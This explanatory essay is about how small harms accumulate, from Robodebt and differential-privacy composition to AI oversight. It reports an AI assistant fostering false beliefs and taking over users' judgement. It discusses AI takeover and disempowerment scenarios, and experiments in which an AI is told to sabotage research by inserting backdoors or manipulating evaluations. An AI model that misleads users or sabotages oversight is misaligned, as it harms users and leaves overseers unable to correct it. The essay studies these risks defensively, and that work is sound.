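Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight (all sums are in Australian dollars) and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the other half, and correctly receives $500 a fortnight. Her average income over the year is $1,000 a fortnight, which would entitle her to only $75 a fortnight. The averaging rule therefore produces a debt of $5,525, or $425 for each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, although she owes nothing.

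The averaging rule works for someone with steady earnings, which many people on benefits don't have. An expert witness for the later public inquiry wrote in The Conversation that students are especially likely to be misjudged, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. The expert also found that averaging contradicted the policies Australian governments had followed since the 1980s.

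*Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a Royal Commission, estimates that the scheme raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly $4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them to repay almost $752 million, often through private debt collectors.

### Why the scheme lasted four years

A single rule produced the 433,000 cases, so one person's successful challenge was evidence that many other debts were wrong. The government did not treat it that way. Each tribunal decision settled one person's debt and left the rule in place. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme survived several official inquiries and numerous tribunal decisions against income averaging.

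Heavy public criticism had begun by the end of 2016, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that followed. The government kept relying on averaging alone until November 2019. The next year it settled a class action and reduced all averaging-based debts to zero.

The Goulburn Post reported that Commissioner Catherine Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Commission also rejected as untrue former prime minister Scott Morrison's evidence that he had been told averaging was established practice. Its findings make Robodebt a poor example of unnoticed drift, because frontline workers, lawyers and the people who received the letters objected. Their objections did not change the policy.

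Several of the 57 recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) are meant to connect individual complaints to decisions about the whole system. They include telling senior officials about legally significant tribunal cases, publishing important social security decisions, and giving frontline staff a better way to report problems. The Commission also recommended letting independent experts examine the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, and considering a body to audit them.

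### Harms that a refund does not undo

The total of wrong debts falls to zero once the government cancels the debts and returns the money, but it leaves out other harm. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that some people went without food, fell into extreme debt or died by suicide. The total also leaves out the time people spent disputing debts and their fear of being treated as criminals.

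*Accountability and justice* adds that the scheme made many people less willing to trust and use government services. If someone stops claiming a benefit they need, that loss doesn't appear in records of wrong debts. The loss of trust may also spread to relatives and neighbours who never received a letter. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect, so we can't assume it was either negligible or permanent.

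In June 2026 a federal judge approved $475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, an average of $3,800 each, which covers part of the gap. SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, exceeding the $1.73 billion in false debts and over three times the sum the government pursued. An official who counted only the money coming in would have recorded each debt letter as a gain.

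The Dutch childcare benefits scandal did similar damage. Over more than a decade, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. Parents could have to repay a whole year's benefit because of minor paperwork mistakes, and the authority used a risk-scoring algorithm that counted foreign nationality against applicants. Many families fell into severe debt, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Australian tribunals had often rejected the averaging rule, although the department kept using it, but the highest Dutch administrative court accepted the harsh reading of the law until 2019, so appeals gave parents much less protection.

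### Accumulative existential risk

Some researchers think AI could do this kind of damage on a far larger scale. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could lead to human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Under the decisive hypothesis, the cause is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent AI taking control of the world's resources. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until another shock causes a collapse.

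According to the accumulative hypothesis, different AI systems first cause local problems, such as disinformation or job losses. These problems spread through connected parts of society and make one another worse, and institutions become less able to repair the damage. Eventually a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes failures everywhere at once. In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, AI-driven cyberattacks cut off power across three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information cannot agree on a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

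The weakest step is the claim that society would keep losing its ability to recover. Suppose a society can absorb a shock of 100 units, and each year new problems reduce that capacity by 5 units while repairs restore 4. After 50 years it can absorb only 50 units. If repairs restored 5 units a year, it could still absorb 100, even with the same problems. The hypothesis therefore needs evidence about repair as well as damage. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still need to develop and validate models of these feedbacks, and that the warning signs of a critical threshold are an open question.

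One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but weaker evidence that they become irreversible, since most of those systems recovered. The 2040 example also relies on a simultaneous attack on three continents' power grids, which would be a catastrophe even in a healthy society, so it is hard to tell how much of the collapse comes from the earlier, smaller problems.

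Kasirzadeh also responds to the objection that so many interacting harms are impossible to track, arguing that their complexity is a reason to monitor them more closely. This is reasonable, but the people monitoring them would need to know what to measure and roughly where the threshold lies.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over society gradually, without a final shock. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they depend on people's work. That dependence creates an incentive to keep people healthy, educated and fairly content. If AI does most of the work, that incentive disappears and deliberate control becomes harder to maintain.

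Companies that let AI make more decisions outcompete those that insist on close human oversight. As AI replaces workers, wages make up a smaller share of income, and businesses have less reason to produce what ordinary people want. Governments collect more of their taxes from AI profits and less from citizens' earnings. They can also use AI in place of officials, soldiers and police officers, who might have refused an unjust order. Elections may continue, but politicians depend on AI systems to draft and explain laws.

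Attempts to solve one problem can make another worse. If people lose their jobs, the government could tax AI companies and give everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the state for money, and the state would no longer depend on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the government. They also expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture.

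This can happen even if every AI system follows instructions. A company's refusal to automate may have almost no marginal effect, because a competitor that does automate takes its customers. Similarly, one more error adds almost no harm when an agent has already made far more than enough errors to cause a disaster.

The weakest step in the argument is from a government that no longer needs people's work to one that no longer answers to them. Kulveit and colleagues support it by pointing to states that live on oil revenue, which are often less responsive to their citizens. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Retired people in many countries also keep a great deal of political influence without doing paid work. Institutions that are already strong may therefore survive citizens' loss of economic leverage. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that Norway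 still relies on human officials, judges and soldiers. They concede that nobody has ever seen a society that did not depend on human participation, so no historical case can settle the question.

### Whether people would push back

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both theories describe a society sliding into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička argues that they include only feedback that worsens the danger and leave out the protest, political conflict and changes in public opinion that could slow or reverse it. Countries may also adopt AI at very different speeds, and people may react strongly to the effects they expect from AI long before those effects occur.

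This criticism is fair about how the scenarios turn out, but it overstates what they omit. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and describes citizens resisting surveillance, though in that account their resistance leads to more surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts and revolutions, and argue that AI would make all of them less effective. The two sides disagree about whether opposition would be strong enough to make the loss of influence fade rather than compound, and neither has measured this.

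Robodebt offers some support to both. People forced a correction through courts, journalism and an election. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* notes that the incoming government had promised the inquiry during its campaign. But the correction took years, even though the rule was simple, the victims could describe what had happened to them, and human officials could give evidence. A system whose decisions nobody could explain would be harder to correct, especially if the courts and the press relied on similar systems.

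Jedlička does not claim that opposition would make the transition safe. Conflict over AI could cause sudden disruption of its own, and he uses historical comparisons to suggest possibilities, not to predict which will occur.

### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a more personal kind of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They counted a conversation as potentially disempowering if it could give the user false beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement with the AI's, or lead the user to hand over important personal decisions. For example, some users sent romantic messages exactly as Claude had written them.

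To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the potential for each kind of harm in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a loose test on a four-level scale, since a model that rated everything "mild" would pass it for every conversation the human didn't rate severe. The results are therefore better treated as rough estimates than as exact rates.

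Severe cases were rare. The most common kind was a severe potential for false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe potential for false beliefs.

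The researchers found signs of actual harm, not only the potential for it. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them, and in 0.018% they appeared to have acted against their own values. These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

A separate sample contained more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms had an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings. The share was also above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but below average when there were signs that they had acted against their values or accepted a moral judgement that was not their own. Users who regret what they did may give a low rating, but people who hold a false belief usually don't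 know it is false.

A developer who trained a model directly on these ratings could therefore be using a corrupted training signal. However, people chose whether to leave a rating, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer to the same question. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to predict which answers people prefer. On 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, selecting the answers this model scored highest did not much change how common such answers were.

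### From one conversation to many

Sharma and colleagues argue that repeated disempowerment compounds, because someone who acts on false beliefs may end up in situations that reflect those beliefs. They could not confirm this from their data, because they analysed each conversation separately and did not follow users over time. Within single conversations, false beliefs tended to escalate as users sought reassurance and built on Claude's replies. Moral judgements, and decisions that users handed over to Claude, more often stayed at the same level.

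How severe conversations are spread across users matters a great deal. Suppose everyone has 1,000 conversations a year, and 0.076% of all conversations are severe. If these are spread evenly, 53% of users will have at least one severe conversation that year, but few will have more than two. If they all involve the same 1% of users, each of those users will have 76 and everyone else will have none. The rate per conversation is the same in both cases, but the second leaves far more room for harm to build up in one person's life.

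Moderate or severe potential became more common over the year the ratings sample covered, particularly after May 2025. This could mean that habits were getting worse or that users had become more willing to discuss personal problems. It could also mean that better models gave people fewer technical failures to complain about, so personal conversations made up a larger share of the ratings.

In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (October 2026), Li, Jiang and Liu argue that researchers should directly study harms that depend on a long history of use. They call the tendency to underestimate these harms "trajectory neglect", which arises because a single dangerous answer is easier to notice, measure and blame on someone. For example, an assistant might repeatedly agree that a user's friends cannot be trusted. Each reply could be sympathetic and acceptable, but together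 they could make it harder for the user to consider other explanations.

Some of the evidence for gradual damage comes from social media. Beyens and colleagues found that social media use was associated with better moods in some teenagers, worse moods in others, and little change in the rest, so an average across all users could hide serious harm to a minority. Brady and colleagues found that people who received approval for expressing moral outrage online were more likely to express it again. AI could strengthen this kind of feedback by writing new replies for each person and remembering earlier conversations. One possible result is a loop in which models and users lock in each other's beliefs.

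Li and colleagues stress that repeated use is not harmful in itself, since people also use AI repeatedly to learn or to get useful support. The few longer studies they discuss have mixed results. In a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, repeated conversations with an overly agreeable AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-life social contact. In a four-week randomised trial, Fang and colleagues found no significant effects from the types of chatbot use they assigned. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may have used it more because they were already lonely or unhappy.

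Several weeks is also short compared with the years over which Robodebt damaged trust or shuttle engineers came to accept eroded seals. Longer studies would help, but following people's conversations for years would require researchers or companies to keep very sensitive records. Li and colleagues therefore recommend asking for consent, collecting as little data as possible and limiting how long anyone keeps it.

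## How a low-stakes setting becomes high-stakes

A company may correctly judge that little depends on any single decision by its AI system, but that judgment can be wrong two years later even if the system still makes the same kinds of decision. Christiano's low-stakes condition depends on the product ρk, where ρ is the most damage one decision can do and k is the number of decisions made before a correction. Both can grow, since running more copies of the system raises k and giving it new permissions raises ρ. Flaws that take a long time to notice have much the same effect as a larger k. Christiano's argument also requires an overseer who can judge the system's decisions well, and that ability can decline.

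### More copies of the same model

Suppose an agent answers 100 customer emails a day, a bad answer costs at most $1 in staff time, and developers retrain the agent every week. One copy answers 700 emails between retrainings, so the company can lose at most $700. If the company runs 10,000 copies, they answer 7 million emails in the same week, and the company could lose up to $7 million. A single email and its answer would look the same in either case.

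The larger operation also brings in more money, so the company might care only about the average loss per decision. That average stays the same under the tighter bound for delayed feedback, which is of order √(kT), because k and T both grow 10,000-fold. It gets 100 times worse under Christiano's own formula. But the company can't tell from either average whether it could survive one very bad week.

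Copies with the same weights also tend to fail together. Suppose each newly trained model has a 1% chance of a serious flaw. If the company used 10,000 separately developed systems with independent flaws, about 100 would be faulty, and almost certainly no more than 150. With 10,000 copies of one model, there is a 99% chance that none is faulty and a 1% chance that all are. The expected number is 100 either way, but a company that can cope with up to 150 faulty systems is safe only if the systems were developed separately. If every weekly update carried a separate 1% risk, the chance of all the copies being faulty at least once in a year would be about 41%.

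Running more copies can also help, because rare flaws show up sooner. Suppose each copy gives 700 answers a week and a flaw makes one answer in 100,000 wrong. A single copy would give a wrong answer about once every 143 weeks, while 10,000 copies would give 70 a week. If each wrong answer has a 1% chance of alerting staff to the flaw, they will notice it after about 100 wrong answers on average, however many copies there are. With 10,000 copies, that takes about ten days. The extra harm from running more copies then comes mostly from the wrong answers they give while developers prepare a fix.

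This works only if the amount of checking grows with the amount of work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which proposes ways to track how far AI is taking over AI research, warns that automated researchers could produce far more experiments, code and decisions for people to review. If the company's staff can check only 700 emails a week, they can read everything a single copy writes, but only one in 10,000 of the emails that 10,000 copies write. In both cases they would see the first wrong answer after about 143 weeks on average. By then the single copy would have made about one such error, and the 10,000 copies about 10,000.

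### The time it takes to notice a flaw

Retraining fixes only errors that somebody has recognised. A system's effective latency is the number of decisions it makes between when a flaw first appears and when an update removes it. This includes the decisions it makes while people notice the flaw, find its cause, change the training signal and retrain the system.

If a flaw takes 52 weeks to find, the 10,000 copies make 364 million decisions in the meantime, and another 7 million during the week of retraining. Switching from weekly to daily retraining would reduce this total by less than 2%, while finding the flaw in 26 weeks would reduce it by almost half.

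Christiano's k measures only how soon developers can train on past decisions. An undiscovered flaw therefore leaves k unchanged and instead raises the error rate ε′ in the regret bound. A company could report the same k every year while its effective latency rose from weeks to years.

Chan and colleagues suggest a way to measure how long it takes to detect defects in AI-generated work. A company would randomly sample that work, such as code changes and analyses of experiments. For each sample, it would record the kind of review done, any defects, how serious they were and when they were found.

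The main weakness is that nobody can measure how long a defect takes to find until someone finds it. Suppose half of all defects take two weeks to find and the other half take two years. After three months, the company's records would include only the first group and show an average of two weeks, when the true average is about a year. Chan and colleagues also note that defects in scientific papers may surface long after publication, and that existing checks may catch human errors more reliably than AI errors.

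### A training signal that gets worse

Errors can also damage the process that should correct them. Wrong answers may get into the examples that guide reviewers, or reviewers may start to rely on the system's own summaries. User ratings can mislead too, for example if people rate disempowering answers highly.

Suppose the email agents make 10,000 errors a month and reviewers miss 10% of them. Missed errors end up in the reviewers' reference material, and every 1,000 of them raise the share that reviewers miss by one percentage point. That share therefore grows by a tenth each month. Reviewers miss 31% of errors after a year and 98% after two years. Meanwhile, the number of errors they record falls from 9,000 a month to about 6,900, and then to about 150, so managers would probably conclude that the agents were improving.

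The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because training the AI system on the errors reviewers catch should lower the total. Regularly working to keep reviewers accurate would also help. If retraining them cut the share of errors they miss by a tenth each month, it would roughly cancel out the decline.

Christiano's low-stakes condition rules out only quick corruption of the training process. He expected retraining to stop slower corruption, but retraining can do that only if the overseer recognises the individual steps as harmful.

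The formal definition also allows slow corruption. Suppose a decision makes the overseer slightly worse at judging future decisions. The harm comes from later bad decisions that the overseer fails to correct. But U_t is defined as if behaviour were aligned at every later decision, so the measured loss is almost zero. A long series of such decisions could leave the overseer unable to judge the system at all, even if ρ and k stayed small throughout. The first faulty safety test in the earlier example counted as harmless for the same reason.

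Christiano's proof avoids this problem by assuming a perfect training signal, which no earlier decision can damage. With a real overseer, anyone who claims a setting is low-stakes has to argue separately that the signal will stay good enough for as long as the system is in use.

Developers can test this by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers find. Chan and colleagues propose experiments in which a company instructs an AI to sabotage research, for example by inserting a backdoor or manipulating an evaluation, and records how often its oversight systems catch the attempt. A falling detection rate would reveal a decline in oversight that ordinary error counts hide. The experiments must run in a controlled environment, which makes them less realistic. They also measure what the oversight systems can catch, which may be more than those systems catch in everyday work.

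### New permissions and growing reliance

A system can also become more dangerous because people let it do more. If the company lets the email agent issue refunds of up to $20 without approval, the emails stay the same, but the maximum loss from one bad answer rises from $1 to $20. The table shows how this increase multiplies with the earlier changes.

| Setting | Decisions before correction | Most that one decision can cost | Most that the company can lose before correction |
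|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, with weekly retraining | 700 | $1 | $700 |
| 10,000 copies | 7 million | $1 | $7 million |
| 10,000 copies and a flaw that takes 52 weeks to find | 371 million | $1 | $371 million |
| The same, with refunds of up to $20 | 371 million | $20 | $7.4 billion |

These figures assume that every decision is as bad as possible. If the flaw affected one email in 10,000, the loss in the last row would be at most $742,000. The company would still have multiplied its exposure by about ten million, even though no single change looked dramatic.

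Reliance raises the stakes even if permissions stay the same. Suppose the company loses $10,000 for every day nobody answers customers. While it still employs people who used to do the job, it can replace a faulty agent within a day. Once they have left, hiring and training new staff might take 60 days, so switching the agent off would cost $600,000. Managers might then leave a faulty agent running because its errors seem cheaper than stopping it, which also increases the effective latency. Christiano's ρ does not include the cost of a shutdown, because U_t is defined on the assumption that an aligned system makes all later decisions.

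Chan and colleagues warn that people in AI research who stop working directly on systems and code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. Companies may also employ fewer researchers, which leaves less time for checking. If automation speeds up progress, individual decisions could also matter more, since training the next model might bring a much larger jump in capabilities than it does today.

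### The gap between oversight needed and achieved

Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. The oversight gap is the difference between how much oversight the process needs and how much it gets. A company may have enough staff and tools to oversee its AI systems properly and still not do so because of cost or negligence.

Automation could also narrow the gap. AI systems leave detailed logs that make their work easier to inspect than a person's, and companies can monitor them continuously, which would be impractical or unacceptable with human staff. AI tools may help with the checking, researchers may have more time for it, and more capable systems may make fewer mistakes than people. The gap is worth measuring because it's uncertain whether automation will widen or narrow it.

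Several of the proposed measures would show whether a setting is becoming high-stakes. A company could keep a list of what its AI systems may do without human approval. It could also survey staff about AI's role in major decisions, such as whether to start a training run, and use software to track how much time researchers spend reviewing AI work. Attempts by AI systems to subvert research would be another sign that more oversight is needed.

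Each measure can mislead on its own. Time spent reviewing does not show how carefully people read. The number of researchers may stay high or even rise until automation is almost complete, because people become more valuable while AI still needs their help. A stable headcount is therefore weak evidence that a company could manage without AI. A rise in recorded defects might mean that the work is getting worse or that reviewers are getting better at finding problems. Chan and colleagues recommend using several measures together, and would be especially concerned if AI's role in high-stakes decisions and the number of defects in its work rose at the same time.

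One proposal is for companies to start with the easiest oversight measures, which are permission lists, surveys about major decisions and time tracking. Tracking defects over time takes the most effort, but without it a company has little idea of its effective latency, so it seems worth starting early.

### Critical slowing down

Ideally, a system would show signs of trouble before it reached a threshold, where the expected harm from one more error can be much greater. Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for such signs in lakes, fish populations and the climate, which can change abruptly after seeming stable for a long time.

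Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, explain why there might be a common warning. A stable system returns to normal after a small disturbance. As it approaches certain kinds of tipping point, the forces that pull it back become weaker, so it takes longer to recover. This is called critical slowing down, and a simple formula shows its effects. If y is the system's distance from its normal state, then

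next y = a × current y + a random shock.

When *a* is 0.5, half of a disturbance remains after one period, and the variance of *y* is about 1.3 times that of the shocks. When *a* is 0.99, a disturbance takes 69 periods to shrink by half, and the variance is about 50 times that of the shocks. Near a tipping point, *a* approaches 1, so possible warning signs are slower recovery, larger fluctuations, and higher autocorrelation (each measurement is more like the one before). In a simulated population close to collapse from overharvesting, the standard deviation was 0.091 and the autocorrelation 0.90, compared with 0.016 and 0.76 far from collapse.

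The signs are much less reliable in practice. Scheffer and colleagues acknowledge that the signs can also appear before non-catastrophic changes. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show them without reaching a tipping point. Their use is limited even for lakes, a standard example, according to *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*.

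The warning signs can also fail to appear. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) explain in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* that a system's recovery may not slow beforehand if a sudden shock or random fluctuation pushes the system into a new state, or if conditions change faster than it can adjust. Some systems recover more quickly as they approach the change. When the signs do appear, they do not show when the change will come or how large it will be.

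*Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) reports that proposed early-warning methods rarely come with expected error rates. These rates matter a great deal when tipping points are rare. Suppose a method detects 80% of approaching tipping points and gives a false alarm in 20% of other cases. If one system in 100 is approaching a tipping point, only about 4% of alarms will be correct.

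Published successes may make early warning signals look more reliable than they are. *How one might miss early warning signals of critical transitions*, a study of two currency markets, surveyed papers from 2014 to 2017 and found that most had detected significant signs before extreme events, while a few reported negative results. A researcher who starts with a record that ends in a crash already knows where to look, unlike someone trying to predict one.

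Warning signs may also be unreliable in social systems, including companies that use AI. According to *Modelling coupled human–environment complexity for the future of the biosphere*, adding human behaviour to models of the environment can mute the usual warning signs of abrupt change. The review also reports that signs from the social part of these models often predicted such changes much better than signs from the environmental part. But that result comes from models, and it doesn't show that similar data would give warning of damage from AI.

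Companies may also have too little data to detect a rise in autocorrelation. Suppose a company records its error rate every week for a year and compares the first half with the second. An increase in autocorrelation from 0.5 to 0.7 would be slightly smaller than the comparison's typical sampling error of about 0.22. Each new model or change in permissions would also make older data less relevant.

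Some thresholds give no such warning even in theory. If 30 misleading papers are enough to misdirect a project, the total rises to 30 with nothing pulling it back towards zero, so there is no recovery whose slowing could serve as a warning.

One idea from this research is still useful for AI oversight. Scheffer and colleagues suggest disturbing a system slightly and timing its recovery, which can be done safely if the disturbance is small enough. A company could plant a harmless error and time how long staff take to find and remove it, or switch an agent off for a day and see how well people manage. Longer recovery times would be a concern with or without a tipping point ahead, because real errors could do more damage.

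### Waiting before using a new model

A company can also give its staff more time by delaying risky uses of a new model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced a trial in which the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. He would like legislation to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Two months earlier, *We Must Pace the Frontier* had argued for slowing progress so that risk prevention "has time to keep up".

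Critics have mostly asked how much the wait would slow AI progress. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that a 14-day wait for each of six model generations would gain only 84 days, and considers this hopelessly inadequate. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that keeping the wait throughout a rapid rise in AI capabilities would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Lifland still thinks the trial is worthwhile, partly as practice. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

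The value of inspection depends more on whether staff can find a serious flaw before the new model starts to influence its successor. Suppose they have the same chance of finding it each week and would take 52 weeks on average. They would have about a 4% chance of finding it within 14 days and a 22% chance within 90 days. If a concentrated search were ten times as fast, the chances would rise to about 32% and 92%. A short wait is therefore useful only if the company uses it for an intensive inspection, and even that inspection would miss many flaws.

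Gould and Bostock point out that during the wait, research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. Any flaw that the two models share can keep affecting that research.

### Questions for re-testing a low-stakes claim

Developers should re-test a low-stakes claim whenever they add copies, extend permissions or lose experienced staff. They should also do so at regular intervals, because detection and oversight can get worse without anyone deciding to change them. They could ask:

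- How many decisions do all the copies together make between updates?
- How long did the last few serious flaws go unnoticed, and how many decisions did the system make in that time?
- What share of planted errors do reviewers catch, and has it fallen?
- Which parts of the training signal do not depend on the system's own output?
- What can the system now do without approval, and what is the most that one action could cost?
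- If the system had to stop tomorrow, who would do its work, and when did they last practise?

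## Ways to account for harm that builds up

A company that re-tests its low-stakes claims may also want to keep a running total of harm so it knows when to stop. Such a total works only if people can say how much harm each new action might add, whatever has already happened. Researchers have come closest to doing this for privacy, where combining statistics can reveal a great deal even if each one reveals nothing alone.

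### How harmless statistics can reveal a database

Suppose a company publishes that 12 of its 50 employees have diabetes, and later publishes that 11 of the 49 employees outside the legal department do. Neither figure identifies anyone, but together they show that the company's only lawyer has diabetes. The harm is superadditive, and an official who checked the second figure without remembering the first would miss it.

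Small errors in the published figures may not prevent this. In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim devised attacks that recover most of a database from inaccurate answers. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who wants to learn one yes-or-no secret about each of *n* people. The attacker can ask how many people in any group have a "yes", and every answer is off by less than a fraction α of *n*.

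In the first attack, the attacker asks about every possible group and then picks any list of secrets that fits all the answers. The list is wrong about at most 4α*n* people. To see why, suppose there are 100 people and each answer is off by less than 5. If the list were wrong about 21 people, at least 11 of those mistakes would go the same way, such as a "no" for someone whose secret is "yes". The attacker has asked about the group made up of those 11 people. The true count for that group and the count from the list differ by 11, but both must be within 5 of the same answer, so they can't differ by more than 10. The list is therefore right about at least 80 people.

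This attack takes 2¹⁰⁰ questions for 100 people, far too many to ask. Dinur and Nissim's second attack can run on an ordinary computer, and the number of questions it needs grows only in proportion to the number of people, *n*. However, it requires the errors in the answers to be well below √*n*. With a million people and answers that are off by 100, the attacker would get about 1% of the secrets wrong, ignoring constant factors.

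The US Census Bureau tested the danger on its own publications. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) used 34 of the 180 sets of tables from that census to rebuild individual records of age, sex, race, ethnicity and census block, an area that may contain only one person. In 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, the tables were enough to prove that the rebuilt records matched the confidential file exactly, with ages grouped into 38 bands. Within those blocks, an attacker could infer, with 95% accuracy, the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million people who differed from the most common type of resident.

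The Bureau had protected individual records from the same file much more carefully than the tables, releasing only a 10% sample and only for areas with at least 100,000 people. Staff had assumed that tables were safer because they contained only totals, which was reasonable for a single table but not for billions of statistics about the same people.

Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected to an earlier version of the test, in which an attacker could reportedly identify 179 million people. Muralidhar argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions were possible and that each would attach different identities to the records. The later figure of 97 million, about 31% of the population, largely avoids this objection because it covers only blocks where an attacker can verify the result.

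### Differential privacy

The reconstruction attacks led researchers to differential privacy, which limits how much each release can reveal about any one person. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, give the standard definition. A randomised method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two databases x and x′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

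P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

If ε is 0.01 and δ is zero, one person's data can make any outcome at most about 1% more likely. To publish a count with this guarantee, a statistician adds random noise, typically of about 1/ε, or 100 people. That hardly affects a count of a million but makes a count of 50 useless.

The main attraction is that the losses from many releases combine predictably. The simplest rule adds up the values of ε, so 10,000 releases at 0.01 have a total of 100. That total is no protection at all, since e¹⁰⁰ is about 10⁴³. The advanced composition theorem gives a much lower figure. For *m* releases, each with δ = 0, the total is at most

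ε(e^ε − 1)*m* + ε√(2*m* ln(1/δ′)),

where δ′ is a small extra chance that the guarantee fails. With 10,000 releases and δ′ = 10⁻⁶, the two terms are 1.0 and 5.3, for a total of about 6.3.

The theorem works because noise sometimes makes a person's presence in the data look more likely and sometimes less, so much of its effect cancels out. The second term covers what remains after this cancelling and grows only as √*m*. The first term is a steady drift that eventually becomes larger. After a million releases, it is about 100 and the second is about 53. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) notes that simple addition is the best possible general rule unless a small δ′ is accepted.

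A total of 6.3 still gives weak protection, because it allows one person's data to make an outcome about 500 times as likely. A statistician who wanted to keep the total at 1 could make 100 releases under simple addition, or about 337 under the advanced theorem.

### Budgets for questions chosen along the way

These calculations assume that someone fixes the number of releases and the privacy loss from each one in advance. In practice, analysts decide what to ask next after seeing earlier answers. Rogers and colleagues therefore define a privacy filter, which stops the analysis before the total loss exceeds a preset budget, and a privacy odometer, which gives an upper limit on the loss so far without a preset budget.

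Simple addition works for both. Suppose the budget is 1 and an analyst has made 60 releases at 0.01 each. If one of the results looks interesting, the analyst can use 0.3 for a more precise answer, which leaves 0.1. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (2026) confirms that the guarantee holds even though the analyst chose the amounts along the way.

Rogers and colleagues show that analysts cannot simply insert the privacy losses they happened to choose into the advanced theorem's formula. They construct a filter that does as well as the theorem up to a constant factor. They also prove that an odometer must sometimes do slightly worse, since its bound has to hold at every moment, including one the analyst picks because the noise has hidden unusually little.

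The Census Bureau used differential privacy, which adds noise to statistics, for the 2020 census. In June 2026, a Department of Commerce order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products*, banned the Bureau from adding noise to any new statistical product. Staff must first try coarsening, such as rounding or grouping ages, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that noise had raised concerns that statistics were less accurate and less trustworthy. The Bureau plans to publish a trial product for the 2030 census in mid-2027.

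Accuracy is a serious concern, especially for small towns and minorities, because the same amount of noise distorts small counts more. But coarsening provides no ε to add up. Even a rounded count has no finite ε, because one extra person can tip it to the next value. Abowd and colleagues also found that the alternatives they tested either failed to protect confidentiality or damaged the figures that states need for drawing electoral districts. The new policy leaves the Bureau without a general way to calculate how much all its tables reveal together.

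### Why most harms have no such budget

A privacy budget works because ε limits the loss from a release, whatever an attacker has already learned. In Christiano's terms, ε is like a bound on the stakes that holds in every state, and statisticians can make it as small as they like by adding noise. No comparable bound would limit the damage from a faulty safety test both when the other test works and when it fails.

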